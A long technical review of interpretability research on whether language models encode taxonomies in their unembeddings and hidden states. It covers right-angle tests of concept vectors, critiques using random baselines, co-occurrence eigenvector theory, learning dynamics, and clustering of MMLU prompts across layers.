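The first edit makes a typical animal word about 170 times more probable relative to a plant word, but on average it barely changes the odds between mammals and reptiles. The odds for individual mammal-reptile pairs vary more, with a change of one standard deviation multiplying or dividing them by 3.4.

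This is weaker evidence than an intervention on running text. The change in log-odds is the same in every context, so Park and colleagues could compute it from the unembeddings alone. They also scored the same words they had used to estimate the vectors. Random vectors would do nearly as well. With 2,048 dimensions, two made-up categories of 200 words each and plain averages as concept vectors, the expected change is about 4.5 for the edited concept and 0 ± 1.4 for a choice below it in the hierarchy. Tests on held-out words or shuffled unembeddings would have distinguished structure in the model from what random vectors produce, but the table includes neither.

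### Nonsense categories give the same pictures

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code on data that should not produce the predicted geometry. They tested emotion words grouped under headings such as joy and sadness, and five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated objects each. They also kept the animal categories but replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random numbers. In every case, their plots showed similar right angles or polytopes. They conclude that both results follow trivially from whitening and high dimension.

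Four words in four dimensions are enough to see why. Suppose whitening has put "owl", "hawk", "trout" and "cod" at right angles to one another, each with length 1. The vectors that meet the definition are then the averages of the words:

- bird = (½, ½, 0, 0)
- animal = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)
- bird − animal = (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼)

The product of the last two is 0, as the theory requires. But it is also 0 for a category made up of "owl" and "trout", or any other pair. Golechha and colleagues make the same point with invented categories called "bleggs" and "rubes". They write the vector for a three-word category as the sum of its word vectors, which gives a product of 1 − 3 = −2 rather than 0, but the right angle does hold if the average is used instead.

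Gemma has 256,000 token vectors in only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot put them all at right angles to one another. It can come close, because cosines between random vectors in that many dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.02.

The polytopes are even easier to get. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space practically never do either, so the shape alone is no evidence of a category. The evidence comes from the held-out words, which project close to the expected point for real concepts and close to 0 for shuffled ones.

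### Which controls separate real concepts from random ones

Park replied that the plot for emotions had not used a vector for joy. Using the same word lists, he found a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and of 0.68 between sadness and the difference sadness − joy. Joy is therefore neither at right angles to sadness, as the plot suggested, nor opposite to it, as Golechha and colleagues had expected. In Park's theory, joy and sadness share an "emotion" component, so any opposition between them should appear only after that component is removed, but he gave no figure for this.

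He agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines, and the revised paper adds several. One replaces the parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine is far from 0. This only partly answers the suggestion that everything in high dimensions is at right angles to everything else. If p and c are unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles, the cosine between p and c − p is −0.71, because c − p contains −p. A cosine near 0 requires c to contain p, which happens automatically when the parent's words include all of the child's words.

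Shuffling the unembeddings tests for this. Each concept keeps its number of words and its place in the tree but is assigned arbitrary words. The cosines stayed close to 0, so on the full data a real taxonomy and a nonsense one both pass the test for right angles. Park and colleagues prove that random vectors should give this result, by the same reasoning as in the four-word example.

They then estimated every concept from its own random 70 per cent of the words, so that the parent's sample no longer included all of the child's. This control does separate real concepts from shuffled ones, since the real concepts stayed near 0 while the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2. The shuffled result is close to chance, because the expected value for averages of random vectors is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.16 if it has four times as many.

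However, this test mainly detects that animal words have something in common. If they share a strong component, two different samples of them have similar averages, and the cosine stays near 0. A random half of the animal words should therefore pass too, even though it is not a meaningful kind of animal. Also, if the parent's vector is the average of all its words and each word belongs to exactly one child, the products ℓ_parent · (ℓ_child − ℓ_parent) have a weighted mean of exactly 0 for any set of words. The useful information is therefore how far individual children depart from 0. A fairer null model would keep the real parents and divide their words at random.

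Similarity between siblings, concepts with a common parent, is better evidence of a taxonomy than similarity between parents and children. Park and colleagues compared the cosines between all pairs of concept vectors with distances in WordNet, and found that siblings such as "bird" and "mammal" had similar vectors. When they shuffled the vectors among words, parents still resembled their children, because they share words, but siblings were nearly at right angles. The similarity between siblings therefore comes from what their different words have in common.

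The theory holds only approximately. By definition, ℓ_bird has a product of 0 with every word that does not name a bird, including all the mammals. The estimated ℓ_mammal is a combination of mammal words, so it should be at right angles to ℓ_bird. But the zero product was tested only on random words, most of which have nothing to do with animals, and birds and mammals that share an "animal" component cannot satisfy it exactly. Nava and Wyart, who explain the geometry by how often words occur near one another, also argue that the geometry does not require exact right angles.

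### When right angles produce an ultrametric

Right angles between concept vectors do not by themselves make the distances between words ultrametric, but with a few more premises they do. Suppose that the vector for a word is the sum of a root vector and one step for each edge on the way down the tree:

owl = root + s(animal) + s(bird) + s(owl)

hawk = root + s(animal) + s(bird) + s(hawk)

Subtracting cancels everything the two words share and leaves s(owl) − s(hawk). If all steps are at right angles to one another, Pythagoras' theorem gives

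|owl − hawk|² = |s(owl)|² + |s(hawk)|².

The squared distance between any two words is the sum of the squared lengths of the steps along the path between them. Squared distance is therefore a tree metric in which the length of each edge is the squared length of its step.

If "trout" is under "fish", "oak" is under "tree", which is under "plant", and every step has length 1, the squared distance from "owl" is 2 to "hawk", 4 to "trout" and 6 to "oak". These match the distances in the original four-word example. The ordinary distances, √2, 2 and √6, are therefore ultrametric too.

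This derivation uses three premises that do not follow from the theorem of Park and colleagues. The first is that the steps from a parent to its children are at right angles. This fails in the four-word example above, where each concept is the average of its words, because bird − animal is the opposite of fish − animal. Whenever a parent is the average of its children, the weighted steps to them add to zero, so they cannot all be at right angles. With k children arranged symmetrically, the cosine between any two steps is −1/(k − 1), which is −1 for two children and about −0.11 for ten. Equal steps at equal angles still give ultrametric distances between the words, but the squared distances no longer equal the sums of squared steps.

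The derivation also assumes that every word is equally far from the root, which holds when all words are at the same depth and the steps at each level have equal lengths. If the last step to "owl" has length 2 instead of 1, the squared distances are 5 for owl–hawk, 7 for owl–trout and 4 for hawk–trout. The distances are no longer ultrametric because the two longest sides differ, although the squared distances still form a tree metric. Branches of WordNet vary in depth, so the assumption would fail for much of the database even if all the steps were at right angles.

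Finally, the sum includes only the taxonomy's directions, but real unembeddings also have to distinguish words by number, spelling and other features. Suppose each word's vector had an added remainder for these features. If all the remainders had the same length and were at right angles to each other and to the taxonomy's directions, they would add the same amount to every squared distance. The distances would remain ultrametric but become more equal, so the tree would look more like a star.

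Taxonomic directions seem to account for only a small part of the distance between words. In 2,048 dimensions, the squared distance between two whitened unembeddings averages 4,096 over the whole vocabulary. Plant and animal words differ by 5.13 on average along the plant–animal direction, which contributes about 26 to the squared distance, or 0.6 per cent of that average. A taxonomy can therefore be recovered from concept vectors even when it is hardly visible in the distances between words.

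Even when all three premises hold, the distances are no longer ultrametric once parent concepts are included. If each step has length 1, "bird", "owl" and "hawk" form a triangle with sides 1, 1 and √2, but an ultrametric requires the two longest sides to be equal. Here "bird" means the concept vector, which Park and colleagues estimate from many words, and the unembedding of the word "bird" may lie elsewhere.

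### Linear maps between hidden states

Whitening with the unembeddings works only for the final layer, and Park and colleagues describe the geometry of earlier layers as an open question. Concepts are also less fixed in those layers. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied 23 models in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* and found that a change of context moves each word's hidden state differently.

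Sakata and colleagues tested whether a taxonomy can be recovered from such states, but not whether its steps are at right angles. Their five domains were locations, research topics, persons, organisations and organisms, and most of the names take several tokens. They kept only the facts that the model got right in a multiple-choice test. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa.

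The method fits a separate map for each domain and level. At one level of the location tree, the map takes the hidden state of "Japan" to that of "Eastern Asia". In Llama 3.1 8B, it takes the child's state in layer 12 to the parent's state in layer 21. Sakata and colleagues estimated the map by measuring how small changes in the child's state affect the parent's state and averaging the results over eight examples, rather than by regression. The inverted map gives a direction even for parents absent from the training data.

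The table compares these directions in Llama 3.1 8B with two simpler methods: the average of the children's hidden states, which is the closest to Park's concept vectors, and a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier. "Recovery" is the share of children assigned to the right parent, and "editing" is the share of edits that succeed.

| Domain | Recovery: average | Recovery: SVM | Recovery: linear map | Editing: average | Editing: SVM | Editing: linear map |
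|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Persons | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

The linear map has the highest score in every column pair, even though Sakata and colleagues trained the SVM on some of the test data. They did this because an SVM cannot predict a parent that is missing from its training data.

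The editing scores depend heavily on the prompt. The main experiments used a multiple-choice format. When Sakata and colleagues instead used plain sentences of the form "X is a Y" or "X is part of Y" with Llama 3.2 3B, the editing score of simple averages rose from 0.43 to 0.74 for locations and from 0.24 to 0.52 for persons. The linear map's score also rose, but its lead over the averages shrank in both domains. A low score for averages therefore does not mean that a model does not use those directions.

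Sakata and colleagues varied the number of dimensions the inverted map could use and found that scores peaked at roughly 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose hidden states have 3,000 to 5,000. They also applied maps trained on one domain to the others. Recovery remained fairly high for many pairs of domains, but editing success dropped sharply, and for some pairs almost no edit worked. The dimensions the maps used also overlapped less between domains than within them. So a direction that identifies an animal's parent group seems to be of little use for changing a city's country.

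Their main claim is that the hierarchies nevertheless have a similar shape in every domain. To measure shape, they used persistent homology, which grows a ball around each point and records the radii at which clusters merge and loops appear or close. They compared these records by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total shift in radii needed to make one record match the other. The mean distance was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary texts, such as film reviews.

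The five hierarchical domains could resemble one another because their points were processed in the same way, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hierarchy. Their points are directions that have been put through the inverted map, averaged and scaled to length 1, whereas the nouns are hidden states taken directly from the model. Putting arbitrary parent labels through the same maps would show how much of the similarity comes from the method. The record of merging clusters also gives only the merger heights under single linkage, not which points merge, so two sets of points with quite different trees can have identical records.

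## Why training on text could produce a taxonomy

Developers train language models to predict text, not to reproduce WordNet, so any taxonomy in the vectors has to come from patterns in the text and from how training turns those patterns into numbers. Nava and Wyart propose that it comes from how often words occur together. Words that are close together in WordNet also tend to occur near one another in text, so vectors that encode only these co-occurrence frequencies will separate the branches of the taxonomy, with the broadest divisions the most prominent.

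### Counting which words occur together

Let P_ij be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of words i and j, and let P_i and P_j be their individual frequencies. The ratio R = P_ij/(P_i P_j) is how many times as often the two words occur together as chance would predict. Nava and Wyart convert it to

M_ij = 2(R − 1)/(R + 1),

which is 0 at chance and always lies between −2 and 2. They took their counts from English Wikipedia. After removing everything except nouns found in WordNet, they counted pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight.

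On average, M falls quickly as the number of links, d, between two words in the taxonomy grows. Nava and Wyart fitted the curve f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 · d), called a kernel. The last column converts the kernel's values back to ratios.

| Links apart | Example | f(d) | Times as often as chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 | 120 |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 |
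| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 |
| 4 | bird, tree | 0.014 | 1.01 |

These are averages over thousands of pairs, and individual pairs vary. The decline also appears among pairs whose closest common ancestor is at the same depth, so it doesn't arise only because closer words share a more specific ancestor.

Word2vec connects these counts to vectors. It is a small neural network from 2013 that learns one vector per word by predicting which words occur nearby. Earlier work showed that, under a simplified version of its training objective, the dot product of the vectors for words i and j approximates M_ij. The axes of the vector space are the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, which equals the sum of the words' squared coordinates along that axis. Vectors with few dimensions keep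 only the axes with the largest eigenvalues.

### The seven-word tree

Nava and Wyart illustrate the theory with a tree in which "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Replacing each entry of M with the kernel's value for that distance gives a seven-by-seven matrix.

Consider the pattern that is 1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for the other words. Multiplying it by the matrix gives "bird" the value

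f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80,

and "fish" the value −1.80. Every other word is equally far from "bird" and "fish", so their contributions cancel and its value stays at 0. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1.80. The split between flower and tree has the same eigenvalue.

For the plant–animal split, give "animal" the value a, "bird" and "fish" the value b, the three plant words the opposite values, and "organism" 0. Multiplication by the matrix changes a and b to

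a′ = (f(0) − f(2)) a + 2(f(1) − f(3)) b = 1.801a + 1.047b

b′ = (f(1) − f(3)) a + (f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4)) b = 0.524a + 2.105b.

An eigenvector requires a′ = λa and b′ = λb, so λ² − 3.906λ + 3.242 = 0. The solutions are 2.71 and 1.20. For λ = 2.71, scaling the pattern to length 1 gives 0.45 for "animal", 0.39 each for "bird" and "fish", and the same numbers negated for the plant words. The pattern therefore separates animal words from plant words by sign.

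The seven eigenvalues are 3.47, 2.71, 1.80, 1.80, 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06. All seven words have the same sign in the pattern for 3.47, so that pattern separates no branches. The pattern for 2.71 separates plants from animals, and the two sibling splits follow. If different words occurred together only as often as expected by chance, all seven eigenvalues would be 1.967, and no division would stand out.

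The same argument works for any perfect binary tree. Swapping the two branches below a node doesn't change their distances to anything outside the node's subtree, so contributions from opposite sides cancel, as they did for "bird" and "fish". Nava and Wyart also prove that the largest eigenvalue for a split cannot decrease as the subtree below it grows taller. The matrix for a taller subtree contains the matrix for a shorter one as its upper-left corner, just as 1.801 appears in the first equation above. Adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix never lowers its largest eigenvalue. They extend the result to trees with more than two children per node, if all nodes at the same depth have the same number of children. WordNet is not that regular, so the result is an approximation for real subtrees.

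The taxonomy is less apparent in the distances between these vectors than in the axes. The squared distance between two words is 2(f(0) − f(d)), which is 1.90 for "bird" and "fish" and 1.98 for "bird" and either "tree" or "flower". The four words at the bottom of the taxonomy form an exact ultrametric, but these two squared distances differ by only 4 per cent. A taxonomy can thus determine the most prominent axes after the first and still leave the words almost equidistant. This may help explain why it is hard to distinguish language models' vectors from noise using tests based on distances.

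### Tests on WordNet subtrees

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart sampled perfect binary trees from 11,735 unambiguous single-token nouns. Each tree had 15 words, with three levels below the root. Only 21 root words had enough suitable descendants, and they sampled up to 5,000 trees for each.

Individual eigenvectors are hard to compare because equal eigenvalues make them ambiguous. Any mixture of the bird–fish and flower–tree patterns is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80, and a little noise in the data determines which mixture appears. Nava and Wyart therefore compared the spaces spanned by the top k eigenvectors of the theoretical and measured matrices, using

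g(k) = (1/k) · ‖UᵀV‖²,

where the columns of U and V are the two sets of eigenvectors and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 when the spaces coincide and averages k/15 for random ones.

Scores were well above those for shuffled labels, both for word2vec vectors and for Gemma 2B's whitened unembeddings. They also exceeded a stricter control that kept the same 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions in the tree, so the result depends on which word is at which position and not just on the vectors in each sample. Using a different formula for the kernel did not change the conclusion. With smaller trees of seven words, 144 roots qualified, and most scored above the stricter control.

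Nava and Wyart computed their word2vec vectors directly from M, the same matrix to which they had fitted the kernel, rather than by training word2vec. The word2vec result therefore mainly confirms that an average trend across the vocabulary also holds within individual trees. Gemma's unembeddings are a better test because they come from a separate training process.

Nava and Wyart also applied the right-angle test of Park and colleagues to vectors generated from the kernel alone. The difference between a child's concept vector and its parent's was nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector, as in Gemma, though with more variation between concepts. Randomly chosen parents and shuffled vectors gave clearly different angles. Vectors that encode only average word counts can therefore pass the test. However, the angles are not exactly 90 degrees even without noise, whereas the theory of Park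 and colleagues requires exact right angles.

However, a match between Gemma and the kernel does not show that word counts caused Gemma's geometry, because the mathematics applies to any matrix whose entries fall with distance in the tree. A model that had learned its taxonomy from sentences such as "An owl is a bird" could have the same leading eigenvectors. To separate these causes, researchers would need to change the training text and see whether the geometry changes.

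The theory also works less well inside the network. Nava and Wyart fed single words such as "Animal" to Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B and found that the alignment in the middle layer's hidden states was still above chance but much weaker, though they did not search for a better layer or prompt. Hu and colleagues compared how language models arrange about 300 words, placing each word in the same set of sentences. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled word2vec or GloVe, another method based on word counts, and the gap widened in later layers. Scrambling the sentences also reduced the similarity. They did not test taxonomies separately, but their results suggest that counts of word pairs explain less about hidden states than about unembeddings.

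### Why training finds broad distinctions first

The eigenvalues measure how much each division contributes to the finished vectors. A different theory concerns the order in which a network learns these divisions. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn, with no other operations in between. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to produce its properties, such as "can fly".

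A singular value decomposition breaks the table of items and properties into patterns that each link a group of items to a group of properties. The strength s of a pattern is its singular value. If the weights start small and random and the inputs are uncorrelated, the network learns the patterns independently.

For one pattern, the network has a weight w₁ in its first layer and a weight w₂ in its second, and it must learn to make their product equal to s. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error, changes them at the rates

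τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₂w₁) and τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₂w₁),

where τ sets the time scale. If both weights start at the same small value, they remain equal. Their product a then obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

While a is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s. It then rises rapidly and levels off at s. Starting from a tiny value ε, it comes within ε of s after about

t = (τ/s) · ln(s/ε).

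The network therefore finishes learning stronger patterns earlier. For example, a dataset could contain a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own. The singular values are √7 for what all four share, √3 for the difference between animals and plants, and 1 each for the difference between the canary and the salmon and the difference between the oak and the rose. With ε = 0.01, the network learns the patterns with these three strengths after about 2.1τ, 3.0τ and 4.6τ. For a while, it separates the animals from the plants but represents the canary and the salmon as nearly the same animal.

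The order depends on having two layers of weights. In a single-layer network, every pattern reaches a given fraction of its final strength at the same time, because the fraction learned is 1 − exp(−t/τ) for any s. With two layers, the change in each layer's weight is proportional to the other layer's weight, so learning starts slowly and speeds up, and stronger patterns speed up sooner.

In the example, the animal–plant pattern has a large singular value because it covers four items and two shared properties. A broad category whose members had little in common could have a smaller singular value than a narrow category with many distinctive properties, and the network would then learn the narrow one first.

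### From property lists to next-token prediction

A language model isn't given a list of properties, but the tokens that follow a context can play a similar role. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) describe the training text as a table with one row per vocabulary token and one column per context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context and 0 otherwise. They subtract each column's mean and decompose the result into singular patterns.

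They argue that, after long training, the model's unembeddings and final hidden states align with these patterns. In their example, training sentences have the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest pattern separates animals from plants, and the next separates mammals from other animals. A two-layer transformer trained on such sentences distinguished animals from plants within 20 epochs (passes through the data). Finer groups, such as organisms that live in water, emerged between epochs 40 and 200.

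The theory covers only part of this result. Zhao and Thrampoulidis prove that stronger patterns appear first when training minimises squared error. They observed the same order with cross-entropy, the measure of error that language models are trained to minimise, but did not prove it. They also assume that vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, but Gemma 2B's vectors have far fewer.

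With more natural text, the strongest patterns were mostly grammatical. Zhao and Thrampoulidis used 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from children's stories or from Wikipedia, and found groups such as past-tense verbs, prepositions, names and numbers. They attribute this to the small samples and simple contexts, and found richer groups in GPT-2. But grammar affects which words can come next so strongly that it may well dominate in larger samples too. The plant–animal split stands out in Nava and Wyart's results partly because they examined only nouns from the same branch of WordNet.

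Another difficulty is that long contexts rarely repeat. Two contexts about birds might each occur once in the training text, followed by different words, so no shared next word would link them. If every context has exactly one correct answer and all answers are equally common, a theory called neural collapse predicts that training will eventually put all the answers' representations at equal distances from one another, with no subgroups.

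Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on three artificial languages in which every context has exactly one correct answer. In the simplest language, each input names a shade of a colour and a variety of a shape, such as dark red and small circle, and the answer is a single label for the combination, such as "red circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight equally common labels. Nothing in the training objective makes "red circle" more similar to "red square" than to "blue star".

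The models nevertheless arranged the inputs by shared colour and shape early in training. At the peak, the similarities between some models' final hidden states correlated almost perfectly with the number of attributes the inputs shared. This structure later faded, and by epoch 10,000 the states had moved towards being equally far apart. Larger models showed both phases more strongly. In a language with nested phrases, narrow models kept more of the early structure.

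A much simpler model without attention, which only adds word vectors and scales the sum to length 1, went through the same two phases. So the early structure probably comes from the inputs. Two contexts that contain "dark red" already have a vector in common, and the model begins to use what they share before it learns to separate every label.

In the colour and shape experiment, groups formed without shared next words, but these groups are not a taxonomy. A red circle shares its colour with a red square, which shares its shape with a blue square, but the red circle and the blue square share neither. The triangle between the three therefore has a single longest side, which violates the ultrametric condition. It is also unclear whether large language models go through the later phase. Zhao and colleagues trained for thousands of passes over the same data, whereas language models are typically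 trained on most of their data only once or a few times. Short contexts at the start of a text also repeat with different continuations.

### Measurements during the training of a language model

Researchers can look for the predicted order in real language models using Pythia, a family of open-weight models with copies, called checkpoints, saved at many points in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applied probes to Pythia's unembeddings for 35 broad WordNet categories. It counted a category as present from the first checkpoint where the probe's balanced accuracy was at least 0.55 and at least 0.05 higher than at the start, if both conditions also held at the next two checkpoints. Balanced accuracy weights members and non-members of a category equally, so guessing scores 0.5.

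In the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, all 35 categories became detectable between steps 128 and 1,000, 19 of them at step 256. Training lasts 143,000 steps, so this was within the first 0.7 per cent. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the categories appeared between steps 128 and 2,000, with a median of 512. The controls, which included shuffled labels, covered only the smaller model.

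For 33 of the 35 categories in each model, the largest gain between neighbouring checkpoints fell in this early period. The paper compares this with the 10 to 13 per cent expected if the largest gain were equally likely to fall between any two neighbouring checkpoints. That baseline is easy to exceed, because almost everything in a network changes fastest near the start of training.

These early categories fit the idea that training quickly picks up simple word statistics. But they don't show that broad distinctions come before fine ones, because the 35 categories are all broad. A direct test would apply the same probes to nested categories, such as animal, bird and owl, using equal numbers of words matched for frequency. Otherwise "owl" might appear later only because it has fewer examples. The checkpoints would also need to be closer together, since the smaller model has only two between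 steps 128 and 1,000.

### Concepts as hidden variables

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start from concepts instead of word counts. In their model, yes-or-no variables, such as whether a word is royal and whether it is female, determine each token. A context fixes some of these variables and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes the royal variable but leaves the female variable open, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

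Suppose that "royal" and "female" are independent, so that contexts that leave the sex open give the same odds for "queen" against "king" as for "woman" against "man". The model's log-odds for "queen" against "king" are the dot product of the context's final state with g("queen") − g("king"), where g(w) is the unembedding vector of the word w. If this product equals the one for "woman" and "man" in every such context, the two unembedding differences must be identical in all the directions spanned by these contexts' final states.

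The result leaves out contexts that do specify the sex, such as "The woman who rules a kingdom is a". In these contexts, the odds for one of the words should be zero. No finite scores can produce zero odds, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart. For a simplified version of the problem with fixed context vectors, Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent turns all such differences towards the same direction. In simulations, common directions emerged even when the relationships between the concepts were random.

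This explains why a concept such as "female" could have the same direction for many different words. It is less suited to taxonomies, because the main proofs assume that every combination of concepts occurs in the training data, and nothing can be a bird without being an animal. The difference between "bird" and "fish" also has no counterpart among plants, whereas the difference between "king" and "queen" has one among commoners.

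The co-occurrence account predicts whether broad or narrow concepts contribute more to the vectors, while the account of Jiang and colleagues does not. The order of the eigenvalues in Gemma is therefore evidence for something beyond the general tendency of concepts to form directions. The two accounts are still compatible, because in both the geometry results from the statistics of text and the training objective, and neither depends on any special feature of the transformer.

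### Where a structure comes from and what it does

Park and colleagues derive their right angles from the requirement that a concept vector should change one concept without disturbing others. Nava and Wyart obtain nearly the same angles from word counts and conclude that the organisation of the vectors "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

Their results weaken the case for a mechanism that specifically handles hierarchies. If word counts alone produce near-right angles, finding such angles in Gemma is little evidence that it has such a mechanism. It is not evidence against one either, because a model with the mechanism could have the same angles. The vectors computed from M show that the geometry can exist where no network uses it, but a language model may still use it.

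Statistics and function are also harder to separate in a language model than in a table of counts, because word counts affect the model's weights only because training rewards better predictions. If a text has just mentioned feathers, several bird words become more likely together, and a direction shared by those words lets the model raise all their scores at once. Every prediction uses the unembeddings, so their arrangement always affects the output. The taxonomy could therefore have a statistical origin and be useful from the beginning of training.

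It is still uncertain whether a model uses the arrangement to reason about categories, for example by inferring that a newly discovered bird probably lays eggs (property induction). Sakata and colleagues edited hidden states and showed that changing certain directions can change a model's answer about a parent category, but the unembeddings could have a different geometry from the one those edits rely on.

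Artificial taxonomies let researchers study what causes hierarchical structure in a model separately from whether the model uses it. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) examines how property induction develops by resuming the training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models from saved checkpoints, with a synthetic taxonomy mixed into their usual text. An experiment of this kind could make invented words co-occur equally often within and across categories, while other sentences state which category each word belongs to. If the words' vectors still separated the categories, co-occurrence could not be the only cause. To test whether the model uses this structure, one could remove the direction shared by a category's members and check whether the model stops extending a new property from one member to the others. If it did, the model would be using that direction, even if co-occurrence had produced it.

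## Nested clusters of hidden states across layers

Word counts may explain how the vectors for single words come to reflect a taxonomy. Hidden states, by contrast, depend on a whole text and change from layer to layer. The usual evidence for hierarchy among them is nested clusters, meaning that any two clusters either share no members or one contains the other. Nesting is weaker than ultrametric structure because it sets no conditions on exact distances.

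The altered four-word example is not ultrametric, but it has clear nested clusters. Owl and hawk are 2 apart and at least 4 from the other words. Owl, hawk and trout are at most 5 apart, and each is 6 from oak. In both groups, the words are closer to each other than to any word outside the group.

The weaker definition is also easier to satisfy by accident. Hierarchical clustering returns nested groups for any data, so the evidence has to come from how well the groups are separated and whether they match labels the clustering did not use.

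### Clusters as hills of density

Density-peak clustering looks for regions where points are crowded together. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, applied a version of it to hidden states. The method first estimates the intrinsic dimension of the cloud of N points. It then computes the density at point i as

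ρᵢ = k/(N Vᵢ),

where Vᵢ is the volume of a ball, in the estimated dimension, that reaches the kth nearest neighbour. Doimo and colleagues used k = 16. In ten dimensions, halving the ball's radius multiplies the density by 1,024, so an error in the dimension matters a great deal. They note that such estimates are reliable up to about 15 to 20 dimensions, and their own clouds had between 4 and 22.

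A point is a peak if it is denser than its 16 nearest neighbours and is not among the 16 nearest neighbours of a denser point. Every other point joins the cluster of its nearest denser neighbour. The saddle point between two clusters is the densest point on their border. If a peak is not significantly denser than the saddle point, the method treats the peak as a random fluctuation and merges the two clusters.

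The saddle points can be used to build a dendrogram. If density is the height of a landscape, a high sea covers everything except the peaks. As the water falls, each island grows, and two islands join when the saddle between them appears. Like the blocks of a dendrogram, islands that have joined never split.

Suppose the log density is 5 at the saddle between birds and fish, 3 between birds and trees, and 1 between fish and trees. In the density landscape, birds and fish join at 5, and trees join them at 3. Doimo and colleagues instead average the saddle values after each merger, which puts the second merger at (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Their dendrograms therefore only approximate the landscape.

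### Subject clusters in few-shot prompts

Doimo and colleagues used 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt in every layer of six models. Two of the models have 70 billion parameters, far more than most models studied in this field. Some prompts contained only the question, and others began with one, two or five solved examples (few-shot prompting).

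They scored the match between clusters and subjects with the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The index starts with the share of question pairs that are together in both groupings or apart in both. It then corrects this share for chance, because a random division into 57 equal groups would agree with 57 equal subjects on about 97 per cent of pairs. After the correction, random groupings score 0 on average and identical ones score 1.

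Without examples, the ARI stayed below 0.27 in all the models, but it rose sharply with five examples. The table gives the values for the best-matching layer (the main text and appendix differ for two models).

| Model | Accuracy with five examples (%) | Clusters | ARI with subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.6 | 60 | 0.76 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.4 | 59 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.5 | 56 | 0.80 |
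| Mistral 7B | 63.7 | 53 or 57 | 0.63 or 0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.5 | 77 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.2 | 69 | 0.72 or 0.65 |

The match is best early in the network, at layer 4 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 7 of 80 in Llama 3 70B. In 75 of the 77 clusters in Llama 3 8B, more than 80 per cent of the questions came from a single subject. The dendrogram for layer 4 has four large groups: medicine and biology; philosophy, jurisprudence and moral disputes; mathematics, physics and chemistry; and machine learning and computer science. Doimo and colleagues found similar groups in the other models. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3 8B with about 6,700 other questions, and the ARI again exceeded 0.8 in the first half of the network.

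Shared text could explain much of this. The example set has only five questions per subject, so every five-example prompt for a subject contains the same five questions, in varying order. Hidden states could cluster because the prompts are mostly identical, whether or not the model recognises the subject. The low ARI without examples fits this explanation, as does the result for Llama 2 7B, which answers fewer than half the questions correctly but matches the subjects better than Llama 3 70B does. A suitable control would divide the questions into arbitrary groups, give each group its own five examples, and check whether these groups cluster equally well.

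Shared examples alone would not put chemistry next to physics, but similar vocabulary or format might. In the dendrogram for Llama 2 70B, any branch that contains both professional medicine and clinical knowledge also contains philosophy, marketing and physics. Professional medicine is between physics and accounting, and history comes just after accounting. Medicine, accounting and history may be near each other because their questions often begin with a long passage or case description. The ARI measures only how well the clusters match individual subjects, so the evidence for the larger groups is that their members look related on the dendrogram.

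The subject clusters disappear around the middle of the network. In Llama 3 8B with examples in the prompt, the number of clusters falls from 60–70 to 10–20 after layer 16.

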